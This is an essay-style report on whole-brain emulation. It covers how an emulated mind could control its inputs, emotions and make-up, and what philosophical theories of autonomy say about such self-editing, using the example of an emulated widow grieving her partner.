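# How far a brain emulation could control its own inputs, make-up and emotions

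## What a brain emulation is and which parts of it can be changed

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the original person did and for the same reasons. The usual proposal is to scan a preserved brain slice by slice at very high resolution, turn the scan into a software model and run it on a computer. People often call this "uploading". Nobody has done it with a human brain, or come close. Everything an emulated person saw or felt would reach her through software, and the quantities behind her moods, memories and values would sit in computer memory, where someone, perhaps she herself, could change them. Such self-control might range from picking what to look at to rewriting her own values. How far it could go, and whether she would still be governing her own life, depends first on what an emulation consists of.

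### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing the second machine's low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) apply it to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. They use "simulation" for something that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for something that also mimics the internal causes of those results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely make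 up something plausible, while an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none.

Sandberg and Bostrom also put the difference formally. Take a system with a state x at time t, a rule f that yields the next state from the present state and the input I, and a rule g that reads off the output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other if it also follows the same rule for moving between states, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition is too strict for brains, because chaotic systems drift apart after the smallest difference at the start, and even three neurons can form a chaotic circuit. The roadmap therefore uses a weaker standard, that an emulation should stay within the range of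 what the original might have done under the same noise.

### From the world to the brain and back

An emulated brain needs something to sense and something to move, so the software in the roadmap's design has three parts: a brain emulator, a body simulator and an environment simulator. Suppose the emulated person sees a cup on a table in a virtual room. The environment simulator stores the cup's shape, surface and position, and calculates what light from it would reach her eyes, in fine detail at the centre of her gaze and coarsely at the edges. The body simulator converts that light into the nerve impulses a living eye would send. The brain emulator uses these impulses and any other inputs arriving at that moment (touch, balance, muscle stretch, perhaps a blood-sugar level) to compute the brain's next state.

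When she reaches for the cup, her new brain states include impulses in motor nerves, which the body simulator turns into muscle contractions and a moving arm. A physics engine in the environment simulator detects that her fingers have met the cup. The contact comes back to her as touch, and the cup's image shifts as she lifts it. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that simulating a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain would need.

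The cup could also be real. In that case, the body simulator only has to translate between nerve signals and the cameras and motors of a robot. *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) points out that the computer can be somewhere else, since having a body then depends on where the signals go. Her view of a real cup would still pass through software.

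Two lines are enough to write down the whole loop:

next state = F(state, input; settings)

input = G(world, action)

The *state* is what the emulated brain is doing at a given moment: which neurons are firing, how much of each chemical is present and where. The *input* is the signals reaching it from the body and surroundings. *Settings* are the lasting quantities, such as which neurons connect, how strongly, and how many receptors of a given kind a cell carries. They include the affective settings, which determine how readily, how strongly and for how long a person feels emotions. Settings also hold most of her composition, meaning her memories, abilities, attachments and values. *F* is the update rule, the biology of neurons written as a program. The *world* is her surroundings and her body, the *action* is the motor signals read from the state, and *G* is everything that happens between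 a movement and the next sensation. State and settings differ mainly in how fast they change. Learning changes the settings of an ordinary brain all the time, and some synapses come and go within days.

In a virtual world, all of these are stored data or program code, and anyone with access can overwrite them. Changing the world or G alters what she will sense. Changing only the input could make her hear a voice in an empty room. Raising a chemical level in the state would act like a dose of a drug and wear off as the brain cleared it, whereas a changed setting would last until something changed it again. Rewriting F is the most drastic change. By the roadmap's test, the result would no longer be an emulation of the original brain, because its rules would no longer match that brain's. With a robot body, the world is physical, so nobody can edit it as data, but the signals from the robot's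 sensors are data as soon as they arrive.

A layer of management software surrounds all this, allotting computing power, keeping backups and guarding against intrusion. Sandberg and Bostrom call it the exoself, a term they take from the novelist Greg Egan, and suggest that it could offer services to the emulated mind through the virtual environment. Any control panel for the emulation's own mind would plausibly belong there, but someone else might control it. Linssen and Lemmens quote Sandberg's 2014 warning that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states.

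### Knowing which number to change

Someone who can change every number in an emulation may still not know which ones to change. A central hypothesis of the 2008 roadmap is that copying a brain takes little understanding of it. Under this hypothesis, a complete inventory of the parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours would be enough, and the running model would think and feel (if it does) whether or not anyone could explain how. This makes an emulation easier to build but is much less help in adjusting one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of a human brain detailed enough to track voltages and ion channels would contain about 10<sup>16</sup> values. A scan could capture a person's calm temperament in those values without revealing which of them make her calm.

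*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 simulated neurons built from the connectome, a map of the neurons and synapses, of one adult female fruit fly. The researchers kept the parameters of an earlier fly-brain model without tuning them and placed the network in a simulated body. Odours and looming objects set the firing of its sensory neurons, and the firing of its leg motor neurons set its gait. The simulated fly found its way around walls to 95% of 32 odour sources. A control network, in which each neuron kept its number and type of connections but had its partners shuffled, reached 18%. Replaying the intact simulated fly's leg commands with the senses switched off reached 2%.

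Even with the whole wiring diagram, the researchers could not always predict what it would do. They expected bitter taste not to suppress the feeding response, because the last step of the bitter pathway looked mostly excitatory, but it suppressed the response anyway. In the emulation, a single odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons of the fly's centre for learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. The researchers traced the excess to one class of cells and found by trial that reducing its output to 15% of the original level brought the median share of active Kenyon cells to 6.8%. They also silenced that class's eleven cell types one at a time, and ten of them had almost no effect alone. Based on the sum of these individual effects, 40% of the Kenyon cells should have stayed active when all eleven types were silenced, but only 3% did. A person who adjusted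 her own mind one setting at a time and noted each result could be just as wrong about the combined effect.

One edit did, in effect, reverse a preference. When the team weakened the synapses that carry signals out of this learning centre, with dopamine as the trigger, the fly began to avoid an odour it had been approaching. But the team knew where to intervene because earlier experiments on living flies had traced approach and avoidance to those output neurons. Nobody has a map that precise for a human attachment.

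### How close the science has come

Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum requirements that a model like this would have to meet to be a candidate emulation, even of a fly. The requirements include complete and verified wiring, diverse cell types, connections that can grow and die back, neurons modelled in several compartments, and interacting systems of neuromodulators. Meeting them would not show how accurate the model was. None of the models they rated scored highly on every count.

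Minnick and colleagues' network is newer than that survey but also falls short. It models each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The rule that turns motor signals into steps allows only forward walking. A stronger signal on one side turns the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly would turn towards it. Of fifteen pathways with a known role in behaviour, seven passed the team's tests outright. Some of the others worked only after the team added features missing from the wiring diagram, such as an electrical synapse or background activity.

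The leading worm model is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the roughly 300 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans* in considerable detail, inside a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm crawls towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its main advance over the older OpenWorm project is that the body sends sensory signals back to the nervous system, whereas in OpenWorm signals ran only from the nervous system to the body. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) still classes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

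Public claims about fly emulation have gone further than the research. The startup Eon Systems claimed a full fruit-fly emulation in a virtual body, but according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, its published brain model was based on earlier academic work, and it had not released the new part, the link between brain and body, at the time. In September 2026, videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code behind them and found that most of those he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single music track and made little use of its vision. He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The October study by Minnick's team does run the full loop with an untrained connectome, which is real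 progress, though the interface is very coarse.

Human brain emulation is much further off. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons in it.

The biggest gap in existing brain models is brain chemistry, which is also what a person would most want to reach to adjust her own mood. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how neurons respond, often across a whole region and over seconds or hours. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and thought it probably crucial to model all their interactions, given their effects on mood, learning and perception. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found that models still largely left them out. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, many of which act as neuromodulators, and no worm simulation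 in their survey accounted for these peptides.

### How much body an emulation needs

The roadmap assumes that accurate behaviour requires the brain and some parts of the body. The 2025 requirements call for roughly all the neurons in the body, and Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the questions that only experiment can settle. The spinal cord holds some of a person's learned control of movement, so an emulation with a generic cord might spend months of subjective time almost paralysed while it adapted. Scanning the cord as well would add little work, since it has about 13.5 million neurons, a ten-thousandth of the brain's number. Modelling body chemistry would take more work, because hormones, nutrients and perhaps immune signals act on the brain, and a model might have to track some 2,000 to 2,500 compounds.

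Linssen and Lemmens go further, claiming that an uploaded person would always need a body, human-like or not. They base this on how the brain is organised. Maps of the body and of the visual field exist well beyond the sensory areas, even in frontal regions involved in planning. The cerebellum, long known for fine motor control, also contributes to language and emotion. Abstract ideas draw on bodily ones, as when people say that prices go up or that the past lies behind them. If sensing, moving and thinking depend on so many of the same parts of the brain, nobody could remove the parts that deal with the body and still have a person who can think.

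That argument is persuasive, but it shows only that an emulation must keep those brain structures, not that they need signals from a live body. The roadmap offers better evidence for that need, citing experiments from the 1960s in which sensory or motor deprivation impaired people's thinking and perception within a few days. Neither argument requires the original body. Any source of rich, well-timed signals might do, although delays, or a mismatch between where an object is seen and where it is felt, quickly disrupt the sense of being in a body.

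### Whether anyone would be there

This report assumes from here on that a brain emulation would be conscious, because questions about its autonomy matter only if it is somebody. The assumption is contested. David Chalmers defends it in his 2010 essay *The Singularity* with a functionalist argument that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. He considers a person whose neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, so that her behaviour never changes. Her experience must then vanish at a single swap, fade gradually or stay. It would be strange for one neuron to make all the difference, and almost as strange for her to go on sincerely reporting vivid colours, with her reasoning intact, while she saw next to nothing. Chalmers concludes that her experience most likely stays. Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything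 and More* (2022), thinks that optimism about emulation goes further than its support justifies. He offers considerations in favour of a biological theory, on which consciousness depends on living tissue and running the right program is not enough. Someone who holds that theory can answer Chalmers by accepting that a person could lose her experience and go on sincerely describing it. No test of behaviour would settle the dispute, since both sides expect the emulation to say that it is conscious.

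## Six degrees of self-control and the tests of autonomy

Consider an emulated woman, Ruth, who is grieving for her partner, Tom. He died before anyone scanned his brain, so she can't get him back. She can still change much about how she lives without him, depending on which parts of the loop between her brain and her surroundings she can control. The table sorts the possibilities into six degrees of control, with an example of what Ruth might do at each.

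| Degree of control | What it changes | What Ruth might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Selecting inputs | What reaches her, through ordinary action such as looking or walking away | She avoids the rooms where Tom's photographs hang. |
| 2. Filtering or cutting off inputs | The signals on their way to her brain | She sets a filter that blanks out Tom's face and name wherever they occur. |
| 3. Writing the world and body | The simulated surroundings and body that produce the signals | She adds a simulated Tom who comes home every evening. |
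| 4. Changing a present mood | Her state | She adjusts a chemical level to get through a dinner with friends. |
| 5. Changing affective settings | The lasting quantities behind her emotions | She lowers the setting that fixes how long any sadness lasts. |
| 6. Changing composition | Her memories, abilities, attachments and values | She deletes her attachment to Tom and keeps her memories of him as plain facts. |

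This order is meant to make the explanation easier and isn't a standard scale, and a higher number doesn't always mean a bigger effect. Ten years with a simulated Tom could change Ruth far more than one easier dinner, because her brain keeps learning from whatever reaches it. The sixth degree can also be narrower than the fifth. If Ruth deleted her attachment to Tom, she could still grieve for her sister, whereas a lower setting for sadness would blunt her grief over every loss.

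Avoiding the photographs differs from filtering them out because Ruth has to know where they are and keep deciding not to look. A filter acts before she sees anything, and it would keep acting even after she had forgotten about it. Her visitors can still see the filtered photograph on the wall, but at the third degree she could remove it from the house altogether. If she had a robot body in a physical house, she could still set the filter but would have to take the photograph down by hand.

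*Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on futures without suffering, contains an example of the difference between the fourth and fifth degrees. It describes people editing boredom out of their lives or gaining direct control over when and how they feel it. People with direct control can still be bored and have to decide each time whether to put up with it, a decision that people who have edited boredom out never face.

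The line between affective settings and composition is the least sharp. Loving someone is partly a readiness to feel certain things about them, and a person's temperament is part of who they are. As a working distinction, affective settings apply to emotions in general, while composition includes ties to particular people, facts and ideals.

### Undoing a change, foreseeing it and vetoing it

Two changes of the same degree can carry very different risks. Much of the risk depends on whether Ruth can reverse the change and foresee its effects, and on who can veto it.

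A chemical dose wears off, and Ruth can switch a filter off if she remembers it is there. The management software might keep the old value of a changed setting. But restoring that value would not make Ruth who she was before, because she would have gone on learning, and restoring a full backup would erase everything she had lived through since it was made. She might also never use the backup. Once she had deleted her attachment to Tom, she might see no reason to want it back, so a change that is easy to undo in the software could still be permanent in practice.

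Ruth would find it harder to foresee the effects of a change to her brain than to get the access needed to make it. When Minnick's team silenced eleven types of neuron in their simulated fly, the combined effect was far larger than the sum of the separate effects, and Ruth's brain is vastly more complicated than a fly's. She could learn about a temporary mood by trying it for an hour. Trying life without her attachment to Tom would teach her less, because she would be reporting on the trial as someone who no longer loved him.

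Ruth might hold the veto alone, share it with a friend, or have to wait a month before a change took effect. Some people would want such limits as a form of self-binding, to guard against choosing badly in a bad week. But if the operator could block her changes or impose others, she would depend on his goodwill even if he never interfered, and political philosophers count that kind of dependence as a loss of freedom in itself.

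### Endorsement and its regress

It is still unsettled whether any of these options would leave Ruth more in charge of her life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, John Christman explains autonomy, put most simply, as governing oneself by desires and traits that do not simply come from outside. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction are the standard threats to autonomy, but disagree about how they stop people from governing themselves. The same encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) traces the difficulty to the governor and the governed being the same person. An army that dictates to a president is a separate party, but a craving that moves an addict is her own, so a theory of autonomy has to explain why the craving is external to her in a way that her other motives are not.

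Harry Frankfurt proposed an answer in 1971. In passages that Pomona College provides to students, he calls a desire to do something a first-order desire and argues that humans are distinctive in also having second-order desires, or desires about their own desires. The desire that actually moves someone to act is her will. She has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton", and he would not count it as a person even if it were human.

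Ruth's grief makes her want to stay in bed. If she stays there while wishing this desire did not move her, then by Frankfurt's test she is not governing herself. But if she thinks Tom deserves a long mourning and wants her sorrow to slow her down, the same desire, equally strong, would be her own. The test concerns only how her motives fit together, so she could pass it even if she were unable to resist the grief.

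Frankfurt also described freedom of the will. *Freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* quotes him as saying that a person has it when he is "free to want what he wants to want". A living widow who wishes she could stop loving her husband can only wait and see, while Ruth could stop tonight by editing herself. Frankfurt's account therefore directly supports the claim that the deepest degree of control is also the most liberating, as long as the edit carries out a wish that is really hers.

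That condition leads to a regress. Suppose that on some days Ruth wants to stop loving Tom, and on others she wants to be someone who would never stop. Which of these second-order desires represents her? If a desire is hers only when a higher-order one supports it, each needs a third-order desire, which needs a fourth, and so on. If the chain can end at the second level, it is unclear why it could not end at the first, with the love itself.

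According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first replied by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance about being moved by them. The later reply is plausible for people as they are, since nobody can get rid of unease just by deciding to, but it is much weaker for an emulation. Ruth's restlessness depends on quantities that she or the operator could change, so a single edit could remove both the attachment and any unease about having removed it. Her satisfaction afterwards would be no evidence that the edit had been her own idea.

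Other philosophers keep the general approach but replace higher-order desires with something steadier. Gary Watson takes a person's point of view to consist of her judgements about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman adds her long-term plans. Agnieszka Jaworska stresses caring, which draws many separate emotions into one structure. Her version makes Ruth's last option, deleting her love for Tom, look stranger, because if what Ruth cares about makes up her point of view, that love is part of the point of view from which she would have to judge the deletion. She might still choose to delete it, since her other cares might outweigh this one, but she could not look back on the deletion afterwards from the point of view she had when she decided on it.

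### How a desire came about

On some accounts, a person is autonomous if her present attitudes fit together, wherever those attitudes came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a strict version would count an addict as autonomous if she had no objection to her addiction. Suppose the operator deletes Ruth's attachment to Tom overnight. She wakes up calm, doesn't miss him, and on reflection is glad that she doesn't. Her attitudes fit together, so she would count as autonomous on these accounts, even though something has plainly gone wrong.

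In the 1990s, John Christman and Alfred Mele each added a condition about how a person came to have her desires or values. For Christman, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the process by which it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process, provided that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. For Mele, a value acquired in a way that bypassed a person's capacities for controlling her own mental life is not autonomously hers if she can't in practice shed it and nothing in her earlier outlook supported it, unless she arranged the bypassing herself.

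Both conditions explain what was wrong with the operator's edit in the night. Ruth would have resisted it had she known, and it bypassed her judgement entirely. Mele's exception is just as important for an emulation, because almost every self-edit above the third degree bypasses the usual routes of persuasion and habit. To stop loving Tom, Ruth changes a stored quantity instead of arguing herself out of it. On Mele's view, this need not count against her autonomy, provided she ordered the change.

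The two philosophers also require a capacity that an edit could damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts of this kind hold that a self-governing person can evaluate her motives against everything else she believes and wants, and can adjust them if they fail that evaluation. She doesn't have to be right about what she has reason to do. If Ruth gave herself a new value but lost the ability to question it in the process, she would have chosen the value freely but would be less able to govern herself when acting on it.

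One objection to historical accounts is that everyone is shaped by influences they had no chance to assess. Ruth got her first values from parents and teachers before she could assess anything, so those influences bypassed her judgement as surely as any edit. A historical account therefore has to explain why some influences undermine autonomy and others merely shape the person who has it. The encyclopedia calls an account incomplete if it simply stipulates that certain influences "pervert" a person's reasoning. Christman tries to do better by appealing to what Ruth would have resisted, but her readiness to resist also came from her upbringing.

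Emulation sharpens a second objection to historical accounts. Two emulated women could have identical settings even though one stopped loving her husband over ten years of reflection and the other stopped because an operator edited her last night. On a historical account, only the first is autonomous in this respect, although both would reason and choose in exactly the same way from now on. A critic can fairly ask what this difference has to do with *governing*, which is something one does in the present. Christman and Mele can reasonably answer that history often changes what a thing is, even when it looks identical to another. A contract signed at gunpoint, for example, differs from one signed freely even if the words are the same.

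### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed their theory in the 1990s as an account of moral responsibility, but philosophers also use its central idea, responsiveness to reasons, to explain autonomy. The control that matters in their theory is guidance control, which requires that the process producing an action be moderately responsive to reasons and be the person's own. Moderate responsiveness means that the person recognises reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern and would, in at least some circumstances, act on a good reason to do otherwise.

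Ruth's habit of avoiding the photographs passes the test easily if she would go into those rooms to answer a call for help. Her filter is more troubling. Suppose that Tom's mother falls ill and sends Ruth a message about it, but the filter blanks the message because it contains Tom's name. Ruth can reason as well as ever, but she never learns of the illness, so she cannot treat it as a reason to act. Critics of Fischer and Ravizza have similarly argued that someone can act against a reason he could not have recognised and still meet their conditions, because his decision-making responds well enough to reasons in general.

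Changing affective settings could do similar damage from the inside. People often notice that something matters because it upsets them, and a woman who could hardly feel sadness might know all the facts about a friend's bereavement and not see why she should visit. It is unclear how far this bears on autonomy, though, because someone who misses many reasons will govern herself badly, but we would need a further argument to show that she isn't governing herself at all.

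Manipulation is a problem here too. Derk Pereboom, who thinks that causal determination rules out moral responsibility, describes a man called Plum who responds to reasons even while others directly manipulate him. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports Fischer's reply that Plum is not responsible, because the process behind his action is not his own. But Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible for his later actions in a second case, where designers did all their work at the start of his life. An operator who nudged Ruth's state from moment to moment would resemble the manipulators in the first case, while one who chose some of her settings before first starting her up would be closer to the designers in the second.

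Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person's ownership of the process behind her actions depends partly on whether she sees herself as the source of what it makes her do. That attitude can be edited as readily as the satisfaction in Frankfurt's account, so no inner sign of approval can alone guarantee an emulation's autonomy. A test of autonomy has to rely more on the history of an edit and its effect on the emulation's grasp of reasons.

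Incompatibilists would reject all these tests because they hold that people do not govern themselves if events outside their control fully determine their motives. An emulation that ran on fixed rules would fail this standard at every degree of control, and so would a living brain if its physics were deterministic. The standard is therefore no use for choosing between the six degrees.

### More control without more autonomy

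Suppose that Ruth has a dial for her present mood. After much thought, she decides to mourn Tom properly and to use the dial only when she has to work. But each evening the pain returns, and she gives in to the urge to turn the dial and regrets it. Every turn is her own action and has exactly the effect she expects. She has more control over her mood than any living widow, but, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she acts on a desire that she does not want to act on. A woman who had no dial but mourned in the way she thought right would be more autonomous than Ruth, despite having less control over her mood.

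Ruth might use a deeper degree of control to remove the urge. That would help if she succeeded, which is a fair reason to think that deeper control can sometimes repair damage done by a shallower degree. But she would still have to make the edit at a moment when the urge was not determining her choice.

In the second case, Ruth faces no temptation. Teachers in the strict community where she grew up taught her that grief was a weakness and that any doubt about this was a symptom of that weakness. She never learned to question the lesson, and the scan copied it. She now has all six degrees of control, a perfect understanding of her own brain and nobody to stop her. She deletes her attachment to Tom, and then her small doubts about deleting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "programmers" of someone indoctrinated in this way would in effect govern that person. Ruth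 has used her own tools to complete her teachers' work more thoroughly than they ever could.

The deletion would be a gain by Frankfurt's original test, since Ruth now has the will she wanted. Christman and Mele would object to how she came by that want. Fischer and Ravizza would ask whether she could recognise a reason to keep grieving, which her schooling makes doubtful. They disagree about the wish behind the edit, and how much Ruth can change doesn't affect that disagreement.

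### Autopotency, the limiting case

Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, called a system "autopotent" if it had "complete power over and knowledge of itself" (Bostrom 1997, *Superintelligences' motivation*, a mailing list post). Such a system would hold every degree of control without limit. Bostrom returns to the idea in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which supposes that technology has gone as far as it can and human nature has become fully malleable. *New Book Summary* explains autopotency in the book as the ability to modify ourselves and our own internal states. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in his review of the book, picks out the example of brain editing that would add new knowledge and skills to a mind without any study.

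The 1997 definition is more demanding because it requires knowledge as well as power. Bostrom meant that the system understood its own architecture as a superb neuroscientist of the future might, not that it could predict everything about itself. An emulation with access to all her stored values but no idea what most of them did would have the power without the knowledge, so she would be far from autopotent and probably in some danger.

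Even complete power over oneself leaves some things out of reach. *New Book Summary* mentions physical limits and limits that come from what people value, such as status, which would stay scarce however people changed themselves. Similarly, Ruth could make herself believe that Tom was alive, but he would still be dead. Autopotency can stop her pain, which is enough if that is all she wants, but it gives her very little if she wants Tom or wants to remember him truthfully.

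Bostrom used this distinction in his 1997 argument about pleasure. If an autopotent system's final goal is pleasure, promising it pleasure for solving a physics problem gives it no reason to do the physics, because it can switch the pleasure on directly, at full strength and for as long as it likes. He concluded that no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist. A system whose final goal was to solve the problem would not be tempted, since neither feeling pleased nor falsely believing that it had succeeded would solve the problem. Bostrom was writing about superintelligent machines, and he warned against assuming that human psychology would carry over to them. An emulated person would keep her human psychology, so she would care about things outside her own head but would also be drawn to relief.

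He also predicted that technologies for changing desires would "promote" second-order desires into power, because people would use them to give themselves the first-order desires they wanted. Forecasting what these people would do would then require knowing only their higher-order desires. The prediction assumes that people would have what Frankfurt calls freedom of the will, so it faces the same regress as his account. If an autopotent Ruth found that her love conflicted with her wish to be rid of it, she could end the conflict by deleting either one. Her second-order desires would determine which she deleted only if something kept them fixed while she chose.

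The economist Robin Hanson (1997), replying on the same mailing list, proposed that a system could prefer stability in one of the areas under its control, so that it wanted to do a certain thing and also wanted to go on wanting it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) later gave a mathematical version of a related idea. In one of its models, every action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the policy for choosing the next action. The agent can make any modification at any time, and the paper proves that such an agent can be built to refrain from doing so, which requires it to take proper account of how a modification would change its later behaviour.

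So an agent with unlimited power over itself does not have to keep rewriting itself. But the agent in the proof has goals that can be written as a single mathematical function, whereas Ruth wants to be free of a love she still feels, and her view of both the love and the wish changes late at night.

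## Choosing, filtering and shutting off inputs

People already manage their feelings by controlling what reaches their senses. A widow might take another road home to avoid passing the hospital, or turn off the radio when a certain song comes on. Ruth could do the same in her simulated house. She could also have software remove Tom from everything she saw and heard before the signals reached her brain. Psychologists have studied the ordinary methods in living people, as well as the extreme case in which almost all input stops. Nobody has tested a filter like Ruth's, so claims about it rest mainly on how it would have to work.

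### Regulating emotion through the senses

In the process model of emotion regulation, which the psychologist James Gross developed in the 1990s, a person enters a situation, attends to part of it, gives that part a meaning, and then responds with feelings, bodily changes and behaviour. *Emotion Regulation* (McRae and Gross, 2020) sorts the ordinary methods of regulation into five families, each of which acts at a different point in this process. The table applies the model to Ruth.

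| Stage | What Ruth might do | Does it work through inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Stay away from a party where Tom's friends will be | Yes |
| Situation modification | Go to the party but ask the host not to play Tom's favourite record | Yes, and in a virtual world it shades into rewriting the surroundings |
| Attentional deployment | Look at the garden instead of his empty chair, or think about work | Partly: moving her eyes changes the input, but moving her thoughts does not |
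| Cognitive change | Remind herself that he had a good life | No, the same input takes on a different meaning |
| Response modulation | Hide her tears, take a sedative or relax her muscles | Mostly not, though relaxing changes the signals from her body |

Choosing situations well takes self-knowledge, because avoiding discomfort now can lead to greater distress later. A shy person who stays at home feels less anxious that night but may be lonelier a year later.

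*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons to find out how well such strategies work. It expressed each effect as a d, the difference between groups in standard deviations. Attentional deployment had no effect on average (d = 0.00), but distraction helped (0.27) and concentrating on the feeling or its causes was counterproductive (−0.26). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 puts the average distracted person ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, which is a modest gain. Cognitive change worked better, at 0.36 overall and 0.45 when people took a different perspective on the event.

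Response modulation had a small effect overall (0.16). Hiding an emotion seemed to work fairly well (0.32), but it mostly changed what other people could see. A textbook chapter, also called *Emotion Regulation*, separates the results by type of measure. Response modulation had a large effect on behaviour (0.90) but no significant effect on what people said they felt, and their bodily reactions changed slightly in the wrong direction.

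Trying not to think about the upsetting event didn't help either (−0.12). The psychologist Daniel Wegner suggested that someone suppressing a thought has to keep checking for it, and that when she is tired or busy the checking brings the thought back. Ruth's filter would do some of this checking for her, but only for what comes in from outside, so memories of Tom would still come to mind.

These figures are least informative about the strategy closest to Ruth's first option. The headline results of Webb and colleagues cover the last three stages of the model and do not estimate the effect of choosing or changing a situation. They show that turning one's attention to something else can help a little, but not that a bereaved person benefits from avoiding certain rooms for a year.

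People often use music to help regulate their attention and emotions. Krueger, in *Music as affective scaffolding*, calls this "offloading", meaning that the music does part of the regulating that listeners would otherwise do themselves. Office workers put on headphones to create "auditory bubbles" that block out distractions and help them manage their attention and energy. At a funeral, organ music before the service covers outside noise and gives the mourners some privacy, and slow hymns then encourage quiet grief. At some African American funerals in the Southern Baptist tradition, mournful hymns are followed by fast songs of praise, which move the congregation from lament to shouting and dancing.

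The headphones crudely combine Ruth's first two degrees of control, since the listener selects one input and drowns out others. Krueger also discusses music as a weapon of torture, where the listener cannot choose what she hears. An emulation could end up in that position if an operator controlled her inputs.

### How a filter would work

If D stands for Ruth's filter, the first line of the loop between her brain and her surroundings becomes:

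next state = F(state, D(input); settings)

With the filter off, D passes everything through unchanged. To remove Tom, it has to recognise him and then put something in his place.

Recognising Tom could be easy in a virtual house, where a photograph is a stored object and the filter could look up which objects show him. If Ruth had a robot body in a physical house, the software would have to find his face in camera images, and would sometimes miss it or block his brother by mistake. His name is easy to detect, but the phrase "your late partner" also refers to him, and the smell of a particular coat might remind Ruth of him. A filter that caught every reminder would need information about what reminds her of him. That information is somewhere in her brain's stored values, in a form that nobody may be able to read. A crude filter would therefore miss some reminders, while a thorough one might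 also remove much of the rest of her life, including old friends and half the streets in her town.

Replacing him raises a different problem, because a filter meant only to leave things out can create false beliefs when it hides the gap. If the filter puts a grey patch over the photograph, Ruth can see that something is missing, but if it paints in the wallpaper behind the frame, she sees an ordinary wall. With language, closing the gap can change the meaning. If a neighbour says, "Tom's sister is in hospital," and the filter cuts the first word without leaving a pause, Ruth hears "sister is in hospital", thinks it means her own sister, and rushes off to find her.

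Ruth could also filter pain. In a virtual body, an injury does only the damage the software specifies, so she might lose little by never feeling pain. In a robot body, she could crush a hand without noticing unless another warning replaced the pain.

Cutting off all the signals from a limb would be riskier. In the McGill University doctoral thesis *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, Doane (1955) reviewed medical evidence that losing an input can itself produce sensations. In one collection of 1,576 amputations, nearly 93% of patients had some form of phantom limb. Some amputees still felt a ring on a missing finger. One estimate was that as many as 75% of phantoms were painful, though another was much lower. Patients whose eyes were bandaged after cataract operations sometimes saw patterns, figures or faces. Doane proposed that normal perception depends on a continual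 and varied supply of sensory signals, and that hallucinations may appear when the supply stops.

If he was right, Ruth might still feel her arm, and it might still hurt, after every nerve in it was silenced. A filter that removed only the pain signals and let touch and position through should be safer. The comparison with amputation is imperfect, because amputation injures nerves and software would not. Doane thought that irritation in the stump contributed to phantom sensations but that it couldn't explain something as specific as the feeling of a ring.

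### Forgotten filters

When Ruth knows about a filter, she can allow for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that Tom's mother will fall seriously ill this winter, and a 90% chance that someone would tell her if it happened. The winter passes and she hears nothing. Without a filter, the silence is good evidence that all is well, and the probability of illness falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024,

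or about 2%. But if she knows that her filter would have blanked any such message, she would have heard nothing either way. The silence tells her nothing, and her estimate should stay at 20%.

If she set the filter years ago and has forgotten it, she will reason as if there were no filter and arrive at 2%, about eight times too low. Her mistake comes from a false belief about how news reaches her, not from her reasoning, and she has no particular cause to examine that belief.

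A forgotten filter can also block its own discovery. If a friend tells Ruth, "You have a filter that hides Tom," the sentence contains his name, so the filter removes all or part of it. She might still notice that conversations stop oddly, or that visitors look at a blank piece of wall. A better filter would hide these oddities too, leaving her no way to work out that it was there.

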